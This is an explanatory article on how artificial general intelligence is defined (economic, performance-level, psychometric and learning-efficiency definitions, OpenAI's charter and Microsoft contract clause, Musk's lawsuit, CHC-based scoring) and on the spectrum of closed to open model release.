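# Artificial general intelligence: how it is defined, and whether it will be closed or open source

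## What "AGI", "open" and "closed" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek have all stated that they intend to build it. They share no test for deciding when they have succeeded, and the same machine can count as AGI under one definition but not under another. Who would control such a machine depends largely on how its developer releases it. People in the field call a model "closed" if it stays on the developer's servers and "open" if anyone can download it, though both words cover several different arrangements.

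### The history of the term

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back to Gubrud (1997). *Nanotechnology and International Security* used it for AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Gubrud's examples ranged from running a mine to planning a battle. Under this definition, a system does not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Its owner could copy it as fast as factories could build the hardware, without spending twenty years educating each copy. Gubrud expected this to upset the balance between armed states, because rivals with fully automated arms production would each feel pressure to start building first.

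AI researchers came to the term separately. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy colleagues. He emailed friends to ask for a better title, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He preferred the new name to "strong AI", partly because the opposite, "weak AI", seemed a poor description of a good chess program, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. He also liked that the name recalled the g factor, the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. The word "general" bothered him a little, since every real system is better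 at some problems than at others.

*Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) presented the term as a name for a body of work that had none. A small workshop had taken place in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and yearly conferences followed from 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel said that many researchers had been working towards general intelligence in private to protect their reputations. He ran the conferences without favouring any method, so people who disagreed about how to build AGI could still meet under its name. That probably helped the term to spread, and it also meant that nobody had to define the goal precisely.

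The goal has since narrowed. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, people first used "AGI" to mean a machine that could do anything a human can, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged behind the rest of computing, most of the field limited the goal to tasks a person does at a computer, and then to most of the economically valuable ones.

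People often confuse AGI with three related terms. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess, even if it does it very well. Superintelligence exceeds every skilled human at intellectual work. Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A narrow system that designed cheap and effective drugs might have effects that large without being AGI. An AGI might also change little, at least for a while, if its developer never released it.

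### Four families of definition

Economic definitions of AGI are often based on the paid work a system can do. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Other economic definitions use the effect on the economy instead. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, lists world economic growth of 10% among the proposed thresholds.

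A performance-level definition rates a system by the share of people it outperforms on each task. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels for non-physical tasks, from "emerging" (on a par with unskilled humans) to "superhuman" (better than all skilled humans). They rated ChatGPT "emerging", so by their scheme a weak form of AGI already existed. METR's own definition in the same briefing is far stricter. It requires automating the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months.

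Psychologists divide human cognition into abilities such as reasoning, memory and verbal knowledge, and test each one separately. A psychometric definition of AGI requires a system to match a human profile across these abilities. In a strict version, exceptional mathematical ability cannot make up for having no memory.

The remaining family is about learning efficiency, or how readily the system picks up skills that nobody trained it for. In 2019, François Chollet released a test based on this idea, the ARC-AGI puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of coloured grids, works out the rule and completes a new grid.

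An invented system shows how far the verdicts can diverge. Call it Ledger. Its makers trained it on the records of thousands of firms, and it handles accounts, contracts, insurance claims and most programming as well as the people who do those jobs, for less money. Suppose that such jobs make up 60% of the wages employers pay for work at a computer. Ledger is then AGI on an economic definition that counts only computer work. Count plumbing and nursing as well, and its share drops to perhaps 30% of all wages, so it fails. On a list of a hundred office tasks it beats the median skilled adult at eighty, but it beats nine adults in ten at only fifteen, so the performance-level verdict depends on which of those bars we pick. It forgets everything when a session ends, which means a psychologist testing its long-term memory would write down a zero. Then someone teaches it a card game invented last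 week. A ten-year-old plays passably after six rounds, and Ledger needs several thousand. On learning efficiency it is nowhere close. (The ten-year-old, of course, fails the economic test.)

Everyone in this story could agree on exactly what Ledger can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. More testing would not settle this, because they disagree about which abilities a system needs to be AGI.

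### Weights, training and access

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights, which start out more or less random. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text or other data, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual continuation, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months.

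Running the finished model means passing an input through the weights to get an output. Each use costs very little compared with training, but it still requires substantial hardware. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) puts Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer.

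Whoever has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A law firm might do this to teach a model its house style, and someone else might do it to remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Distillation does not require the original weights. An outsider sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy is usually less capable than the original, but its maker gets some of the original's ability without repeating all the work behind it.

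Most users never handle a model's weights. Their software sends requests to the developer's servers and receives answers through an API (application programming interface). Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can filter, log or slow down requests and close accounts. These measures, together with the refusals the model was trained to make, are the model's safeguards. A person who runs a private copy can leave out the filters and the logging.

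### The steps of release

Irene Solaiman, then at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, argued in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that access to AI systems is a range rather than a choice between open and closed. She described six levels, from fully closed to fully open, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022. More open systems are easier for outsiders to study and audit, but their developers have less control over misuse. Five levels, adapted from her scale, describe how companies now handle access to their most capable models.

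| Step | Who can run the model | Who can inspect it | Who can change it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment: use inside the company only | The developer's staff | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer |
| Trusted access: release to vetted users | Staff and vetted users, normally on the developer's servers | Vetted users see outputs and whatever else the developer shows them | The developer, and vetted users if it offers them fine-tuning | The developer, one user at a time if it likes |
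| Public API | Any customer, on the developer's terms | Customers see outputs | The developer, and customers if it offers them fine-tuning | The developer |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Anyone can examine the weights, but usually not the training data or full training code | Anyone, by fine-tuning | Nobody, once copies have spread |
| Full open source | Anyone with enough hardware | Anyone can examine the weights, the code and an account of the data | Anyone, up to retraining from scratch if they can afford it | Nobody, once copies have spread |

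At the internal step, the public may not know that the model exists. Even when a company announces such a model, as Google did with its image generator Imagen, outsiders see only the examples the company picks.

Trusted access works fairly well while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can cut off a user who breaks the rules. It works badly for downloads, because an approved user can pass the files to a colleague without the developer being able to see it. Solaiman's example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI offered on its own servers in 2022 before publishing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after that server-only stage began. She still considers such restrictions useful because they create some obstacle, but they leave the developer to decide who deserves access.

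A public API lets outsiders use a model without giving them a copy. They can sometimes learn more about the model than the developer publishes. For example, outside researchers worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by running tests through the API. But without a copy, users lose access if the developer withdraws it, and a government can pressure the developer to do so. Stanford HAI reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to force Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline.

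Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. It can delete its own download page and change the licence for later versions, but the copies on other people's machines will keep working. Most individuals still lack the hardware to run the largest models themselves, but they can rent a model from another company that hosts it. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) emphasises this choice between providers, with good reason, because a customer who dislikes one host's prices or rules can move to another and keep the same model.

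### What "open source" adds to open weights

Companies often describe a model as open source when they have published only its weights. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate definition for AI. Under it, a developer must let anyone use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, all without asking permission. So that people can do this in practice, the developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition calls this detail "data information".

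The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* requires "data information" to include the data itself only when the developer may lawfully share it. The developer must say where to get data that is public or for sale. It must describe data it cannot share, such as medical records, in enough detail for a hospital, say, to assemble a matching set from its own patients. Some critics want all training data published, because otherwise nobody can fully reproduce or check a model. The organisation replies that requiring this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models built on freely shareable data.

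Few well-known models meet even this looser standard. When volunteers tested the definition, OLMo from the research institute Ai2, Pythia from EleutherAI and Google's older T5 were among the models that passed, while Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Phi-2 failed. A permissive licence alone is not enough. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla survey carry a licence the organisation approves, but this does not show whether their makers disclosed code and data.

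Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data information that the open source AI definition asks for. Mozilla prints the ten criteria of the older software definition beside this result, which is slightly confusing because the data requirement comes from the AI definition. Full open source is still possible, and Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together.

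The missing parts matter for control. Researchers with OLMo's full training data and intermediate versions could insert new facts into the data and watch the model memorise or forget them, which nobody can do with the finished weights alone. People who have only the weights can use and adapt the model, but to get a successor they must rely on the developer or make a much larger effort themselves. James Landay of Stanford HAI calls releasing only the weights "open distribution" rather than an open model. The distinction matters less to someone worried about misuse, because the weights are enough to run the system and strip out its refusals.

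### Where the two questions meet

A definition of AGI has practical effects when a contract or law attaches consequences to it. A contract can end certain rights when a system qualifies as AGI, and a law could impose duties at the same point. According to press coverage that METR cites, Microsoft and OpenAI settled on a threshold of $100 billion in profits. The developer of a closed model that qualifies can submit it for testing, restrict it or switch it off. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, although a court can still bind the people it can find. People who download an open-weight model also keep fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools, so a model that falls short of a definition at release could meet it a year later, in the hands of people its developer doesn't know.

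## OpenAI's definition and its contract with Microsoft

From July 2019 to April 2026, a definition of AGI helped decide which companies could use OpenAI's technology. OpenAI published the definition in its charter in 2018. A year later it put nearly the same words into the contract under which Microsoft began to finance it. The contract gave Microsoft a licence to OpenAI's technology only up to the point of AGI, so billions of dollars for both companies depended on a definition about a dozen words long. In 2024 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued in a lawsuit that OpenAI had already built AGI.

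### The charter's wording

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Someone would have to settle several questions before using this definition to test whether a system is AGI.

The first is how autonomous the system has to be. A program that prepares a company's tax return might stop to ask a person which of two invoices is correct. Most people would call it highly autonomous if it needed an answer once a week, but if it needs one every ten minutes, it is a fast assistant. The charter doesn't specify how often a system can need help and still count as highly autonomous.

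OpenAI's definition also leaves open which humans the system must outperform. Most adults cannot translate a contract from Japanese, so beating the average adult at translation is easy. A comparison with professional translators makes more sense, but OpenAI did not specify whether the system must beat the typical professional or the best one. Translators also use AI themselves now. If the system has to beat a translator who has the latest software, the standard rises every time the software improves. "Outperform" could also mean better, faster or cheaper. A system that drafted slightly worse contracts than lawyers do, at a hundredth of the price, would probably take over a lot of contract drafting.

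"Most" presumably means more than half, but it is unclear whether that is half of workers or half of wages. In a town with sixty office assistants who earn $40,000 a year each and ten lawyers who earn $300,000 each, a system that outperforms only the lawyers covers one worker in seven but 56% of wages. It therefore meets the definition only if we count wages.

A less obvious problem with the definition is that "economically valuable work" changes over time, so anyone applying it has to choose a year. Once a machine does a job for almost nothing, employers stop paying people much to do it, and the jobs that machines can't do make up a larger part of what is left. Most people worked on farms in 1800, so a fleet of self-driving farm machines would go a long way towards meeting the definition if we judged it against the jobs of that year, but it would cover only a few per cent of the jobs in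 a rich country today.

The largest gap in the definition is physical work, which decided whether Ledger passed. The charter doesn't exclude it, but many readers do. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as a system that performs most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. This version leaves out manual labour and requires the system only to match people, rather than outperform them.

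OpenAI has not kept to one description either. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in July 2019, it wrote that an AGI would master a field as well as a world expert, and would master more fields than any one human. A system with a world expert's command of physics, law and musical composition might fit that description and still be useless for most jobs. A later OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work.

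In the charter, OpenAI also warned that it would publish less of its research as safety concerns grew. It promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. A typical trigger would be the rival having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would have to estimate the rival's chances itself, using the definition above.

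### How the clause worked

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power. It said that building a product would change its focus, so it chose to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), collects this statement and the later ones.

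The contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in Musk's trial. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it is 36 pages long and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system" that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The charter uses the plural "systems". Thirty specialised programs that together covered most jobs could arguably count as AGI under the charter, but Microsoft could have replied that the contract required one system to do all of that work.

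Microsoft invested in return for a licence to use and sell what OpenAI built. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide whether a system met the definition. If it decided that one did, the licence would no longer apply, and the board could do whatever it thought would make AGI benefit humanity. The technology writer M.G. Siegler points out that this could have meant publishing the technology as open source or shutting it off. Willison describes Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology as becoming "null and void", but the phrase "pre-AGI technologies" suggests that Microsoft might have kept the older models.

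The clause made some sense for a charity that had promised AGI to everyone and needed a rich partner. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a 2018 term sheet in which OpenAI just as bluntly advised other investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI.

But OpenAI decided when AGI had arrived, and it had a stake in that decision. An early declaration would have let OpenAI withhold its most valuable system from Microsoft and offer it to other partners. It would also have angered Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's money and servers, so OpenAI had reasons to wait while it still needed both. Microsoft gained from every year of delay. If OpenAI had declared AGI early, Microsoft could have sued, and the case would have depended on the meaning of words like "most" and "highly".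 OpenAI could benefit from the clause without ever using it, since Microsoft had to negotiate every new deal knowing that OpenAI might.

Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote that some Microsoft executives had thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start. Microsoft accepted it because the company was so far behind in AI in 2019. According to the same report, OpenAI executives discussed whether to declare AGI by releasing a coding agent, a program that writes software on its own, if it was better than an advanced human programmer. This would have been a weak case under the charter's wording, because programming is well paid but makes up far less than half of the economy.

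### The $100 billion threshold

The two companies tried to make the test more concrete in 2023. *The Information*, whose report Willison quotes, obtained documents showing that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Futurism instead describes the profit test as a second route, called "sufficient AGI", that OpenAI could use besides declaring AGI in the ordinary sense.

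The figure probably comes from the limits that OpenAI had placed on its investors' returns. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unsigned digest of the court papers, puts Microsoft's maximum return at $20 billion on its first $1 billion, $12 billion on the next $2 billion and $60 billion on the $10 billion it committed in 2023, for a total of $92 billion. If the digest is right, Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI had roughly the means to pay it in full. This is quite sensible as a commercial term, and it meant that OpenAI could not end the licence by giving an impressive demonstration.

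Profit is a poor measure of generality, though, because a very narrow product can make a great deal of money. A program that only chose which advertisements to show could earn $5 billion a year, and after twenty years it would have earned $100 billion without learning to do anything else. A system that could do every job in the economy, meanwhile, might earn nothing if its owner gave it away.

Profit also depends on what other companies do. Suppose a developer's system is on course to make a $100 billion profit, and a rival then publishes an equally good one for anyone to download. The developer loses customers, prices collapse, and its forecast profit drops to $10 billion. Its system is as capable as before but no longer meets the threshold. A higher electricity price or a new tax could have the same effect.

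The wording that *The Information* reported refers to the *ability* to generate the profits, so a powerful new system might have qualified as AGI before OpenAI had earned the money. But someone would then have had to predict many years of sales, and the two companies would have had strong reasons to disagree about the prediction.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune. That month, OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement as part of a restructuring that left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a stake worth around $135 billion (Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025). They revised the terms again on 27 April 2026, and each posted the same list of changes (OpenAI, 2026).

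| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | No mention |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No mention |
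| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API only through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, until AGI (with an exception for US national security customers); other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, normally on Azure first |

The October terms removed the worst risk for Microsoft, since its rights to OpenAI's models would now survive AGI. But a declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's research methods. In one respect, OpenAI had more to gain from an early declaration than before, because it could get these benefits without cutting Microsoft off completely. The panel was there to stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too soon.

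The panel's work began only after OpenAI had declared AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI but delayed declaring it, the published terms gave neither the panel nor Microsoft a way to force a decision on whether it had. Microsoft's announcement also left out who would choose the experts and which definition they would apply.

Two other changes in October affected who might end up with AGI. Microsoft gained the right to pursue it alone or with other partners, but accepted limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared. OpenAI gained the right to release open-weight models that met capability criteria, which were not specified in the announcement.

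On 27 February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, were unchanged. Two months later, neither announcement mentioned AGI. Willison took the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and he noted that *The Verge* had reached the same conclusion. This is an inference, since the companies published a summary and not the amended contract. It is a strong inference because fixed dates now govern the licence and the payments, and a declaration of AGI would not change either.

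Siegler reads the revision as a trade in which Microsoft let OpenAI sell through other cloud companies, and OpenAI gave up the clause that had let it threaten to take its technology back. Amazon, which wanted to offer OpenAI's models, had an event planned for the next day. Under the published terms, if OpenAI builds AGI before the end of 2032, Microsoft and any other company OpenAI chooses to license will be able to use it, but neither version of the contract gives the public that right.

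### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, and by 2023 he also owned a competitor, xAI. In a text message that May, one of the trial exhibits, he worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". The clause was supposed to prevent that, but it could work only if OpenAI's board was willing to use it.

Musk filed his *Complaint* (2024) in a San Francisco court on 29 February, asking the court to intervene where OpenAI's board had not. He contended that GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, could be viewed as AGI, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* reported. If so, OpenAI had licensed to Microsoft something it had promised to keep for humanity.

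Musk filed a new suit in federal court in August, as The Decoder reported in *Musk's new lawsuit against OpenAI argues Microsoft contract is invalid* (2024). He asked the judge to declare Microsoft's whole licence void or, failing that, to rule that GPT-4, two later versions of it and OpenAI's "other next generation large language models" were AGI and so fell outside the licence. legalpdf reprinted these requests in *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*. The inclusion of "next generation" models is remarkable because the court had no way to examine their abilities. OpenAI and the other defendants denied all of Musk's claims.

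Musk's claim was weak under the charter's wording. GPT-4 mostly answered one request at a time and needed a person to check and use the result, so it is hard to describe as highly autonomous. It could pass many professional exams, but it did not outperform professionals at most of their jobs. Musk's claim would have been stronger under the Google DeepMind levels, by which ChatGPT already counted as "emerging" AGI. Siegler presumed that nobody really thought GPT-4 was fully intelligent, but he still thought the argument was clever, because it used OpenAI's own clause against it and nobody had a concrete definition to refute it with. A jury could have ended up deciding the question.

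Musk's lawsuit never settled whether GPT-4 counted as AGI. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026, the same day that OpenAI and Microsoft announced their revised agreement. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jurors had answered questions only about the time limit. According to Ithildin, the claims against OpenAI that the judge had cleared for this trial concerned charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment, so even a win for Musk might have left GPT-4's status undecided.

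Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026). His chances do not look good. The judge considered the time limit a question of fact and said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026).

### For and against an economic definition

Despite this history, there is a good argument for defining AGI by the work it can do. Most people who are worried or excited about AGI are thinking of its effects on jobs and incomes, and of the power it would give its owner. A system that outperformed people at most paid work would have those effects whether or not it resembled a human mind. A system that got perfect exam results but couldn't be trusted with a company's payroll would change much less. Gubrud's original 1997 definition was also based on practical use. Success at paid work is also harder to fake than a good exam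 result. A developer can train a model on questions similar to those in a test, but a business will notice sooner or later if its accounts are wrong.

But a machine's effect on the economy depends on much more than the machine itself. A system that does a clerk's job perfectly well and costs $15 an hour to run will replace clerks who earn $25 an hour but not those who earn $6, so judged by its economic effect, it looks far more general in Zurich than in Dhaka. If the law lets only licensed doctors sign prescriptions, software that diagnoses better than they do has no share of that market. Even where the law allows it, firms can take years to reorganise around a new tool.

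A defender of the charter can fairly reply that these points count only against measuring AGI by profits, growth or jobs lost. OpenAI wrote "outperform", and a system can outperform doctors without any hospital using it. But this reply gives up much of what made the economic definition attractive, because market results would no longer show whether a system is AGI. Somebody would have to test the system on thousands of jobs, choose the people to compare it with and decide how much each job counts.

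So far the people making those choices have had money at stake. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI when it suited them, Microsoft stood to gain from denying it, and Musk ran a rival company while he argued that AGI had arrived in 2023. OpenAI now puts less emphasis on the term. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found its new principles more concerned with the present than the charter had been, although OpenAI's *Our principles* still anticipates periods of working with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. Definitions that aren't economic would create the same conflict of interest. If the contract had used a score on a battery of mental tests, the companies would have argued about which tests to include. They would at least have had a number to argue about, whereas nobody has published a list of the jobs that make up "most economically valuable work".

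## Scoring AI on human ability tests

In October 2025, 33 researchers proposed defining AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, includes a list of tests, most of them adapted from ones psychologists use on people, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. The group includes Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who have argued in public for years about how to build intelligent machines, so people with quite different expectations of AI could agree on this definition.

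### The theory behind the tests

The list follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which sorts human mental abilities by how people's test scores vary together. For example, people who know a lot of rare words usually know a lot of capital cities too, and those who can picture a block turned on its side can usually picture a folded sheet of paper. A statistical method called factor analysis finds these clusters of related scores, and psychologists treat each cluster as a sign of one underlying ability.

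The clusters also overlap. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the others, and he attributed this to a general ability, g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. CHC therefore has three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits, at the bottom.

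Psychologists still disagree about whether g is something in the brain or only a convenient summary. Even so, by the 2000s publishers had revised almost all the major one-on-one intelligence tests along CHC lines. Hendrycks and colleagues score ten broad abilities from CHC's middle layer separately and don't measure g.

### How a system earns its points

Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

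| Domain | An example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put three nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
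| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The ten points in each domain are divided among narrower abilities, often with a pass mark on an existing test. In science, for example, a system gets both available points if it earns the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology on American exams for university credit. For induction, the grader uses Raven's matrices, which are grids of shapes with one missing shape that the test-taker has to work out. A system below the human median gets no points, one above the median gets one, and one in the top 10% gets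 two. The grader does this twice, once with pictures and once with the shapes described in words.

GPT-5's seven points for reasoning include two for keeping track of what other people know, such as whether Mary knows about the mould when she picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside. It scored zero for adaptation, which the grader tests with a card game. The player isn't told the sorting rule, only whether each move is right or wrong, and the rule changes without warning.

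Pass marks make the score rather coarse. To earn the four points for not making things up, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5% of a set of short factual questions. If a developer cut its model's rate of false answers from 40% to 10%, users would notice the improvement, but the model would still earn none of those points.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing one set of questions, so that graders can use the best tests available at the time. They also want graders to reword questions to catch models that have memorised the answers. Anyone can carry out the assessment, but two careful graders could easily reach different totals.

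A score of 100% is also a higher bar than "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks for induction require scoring in the top 10% of people. Full marks for visual processing require making a short video of something like a grizzly bear catching a fish, which no human can do without equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not simply someone with a degree. By this standard, most graduates would presumably fall short of general intelligence.

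A system could score 100% and still be a poor employee, because the score doesn't measure physical abilities, the ability to make money, or autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "replacement AI", for a system that does almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. OpenAI's charter begins its definition of AGI with autonomy, but in this score planning is worth one point in a hundred, and no points depend on how long a system can work before someone has to step in.

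### The zero for long-term memory

Neither model earned any points for storing new memories. To test this ability, the grader gives the system something to remember, ends the session and asks about it in a new one, with external tools such as internet search switched off. In one example, the system reads a 3,000-word story with several plot lines. After the system has had 48 hours' worth of other experience, the grader asks what the characters wanted and what happened to them. In other examples, the system has to remember an invented cipher, a phone number, or a user's wish to end formal emails with "Best" and emails to a partner with "Love".

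The zeros arise because training sets the models' weights and ordinary use does not change them. During a session, a model relies on its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once.

Developers get around this by giving models longer context windows or connecting them to a searchable database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make systems look more general than they are. Long contexts take a lot of computation to process and can't hold weeks of work, and a system doesn't learn from the facts it looks up in a database. The researchers suggest a better solution, an add-on that keeps adjusting the model's weights as new experience comes in. If a model can be downloaded, outsiders could try to build this add-on.

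The workarounds do have some merit, though. Krakauer compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence without letting them write anything down. A bookkeeper with severe amnesia could look up a client's address in her notebook, but she would have to relearn bookkeeping every morning. A model's handicap is smaller than hers because it can read a thick notebook in seconds, but notes still work much better for facts such as phone numbers than for skills that take a month of practice.

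It is unclear how much newer models have improved, because in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. That year is nearly over, but they have published no score for a model released in 2026 to check the prediction against.

### How to average ten scores

The total is the arithmetic mean of the domain scores, so a system can offset complete failure in one domain by doing well in the others. A system that scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth gets a total of 81% (9 × 90 ÷ 10), the same as a system that scores 81% in every domain.

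The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, differs between the two systems. The even system still gets 81%, but the uneven one gets 0% because one of its scores is zero. This is harsh, and it also makes the result sensitive to small changes in very low scores. If the uneven system scored just 1% in its worst domain, its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 57%, while its arithmetic mean would rise only from 81% to 81.1%.

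Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total score can mislead, since a system with 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to keep a single score but make it penalise gaps in ability.

Fourati's method uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent, p. We raise each score to the power p, average the results, and then raise that average to the power 1/p. With two scores of 100 and 25, p = 1 gives the ordinary mean, 62.5. As p falls, the lower score counts for more, and the result drops to 50 at p = 0 (the geometric mean) and 40 at p = −1 (the harmonic mean). If p keeps falling, the result approaches the lower score, 25.

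Nobody knows which p is right, so Fourati calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results (the area under the curve divided by the width of the range). A system with equal scores everywhere is not penalized, because its mean is the same for every p. Fourati's figures for the two models use a total of 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the current total.

| Exponent p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
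|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the range | 7% | 24% |

The 16% in the middle is odd, since GPT-5's scores include a zero and their geometric mean should therefore be zero. Zero can't be raised to a negative power, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and the 16% depends on the number chosen. A number a hundred times smaller would give about 10%.

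The measure is also very sensitive to memory. Fourati tried raising GPT-5's memory storage score to 30% without changing its other scores. With the current domain scores, that raises the arithmetic mean only from 57% to 60%, but it more than doubles Fourati's measure, to about 54%. A company that partly fixed its model's memory could therefore make the improvement look small or large by choosing which measure to report.

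Another problem is that the result depends on how finely we divide the tests. When Fourati applies the geometric mean inside each domain as well, GPT-5's on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19%, and its auditory processing falls from 60% to nearly zero. The auditory score falls so far because GPT-5 got no marks for rhythm or musical judgement, even though it got full marks for transcribing speech. A score near zero is misleading here, since many people who can't keep a beat can hear well.

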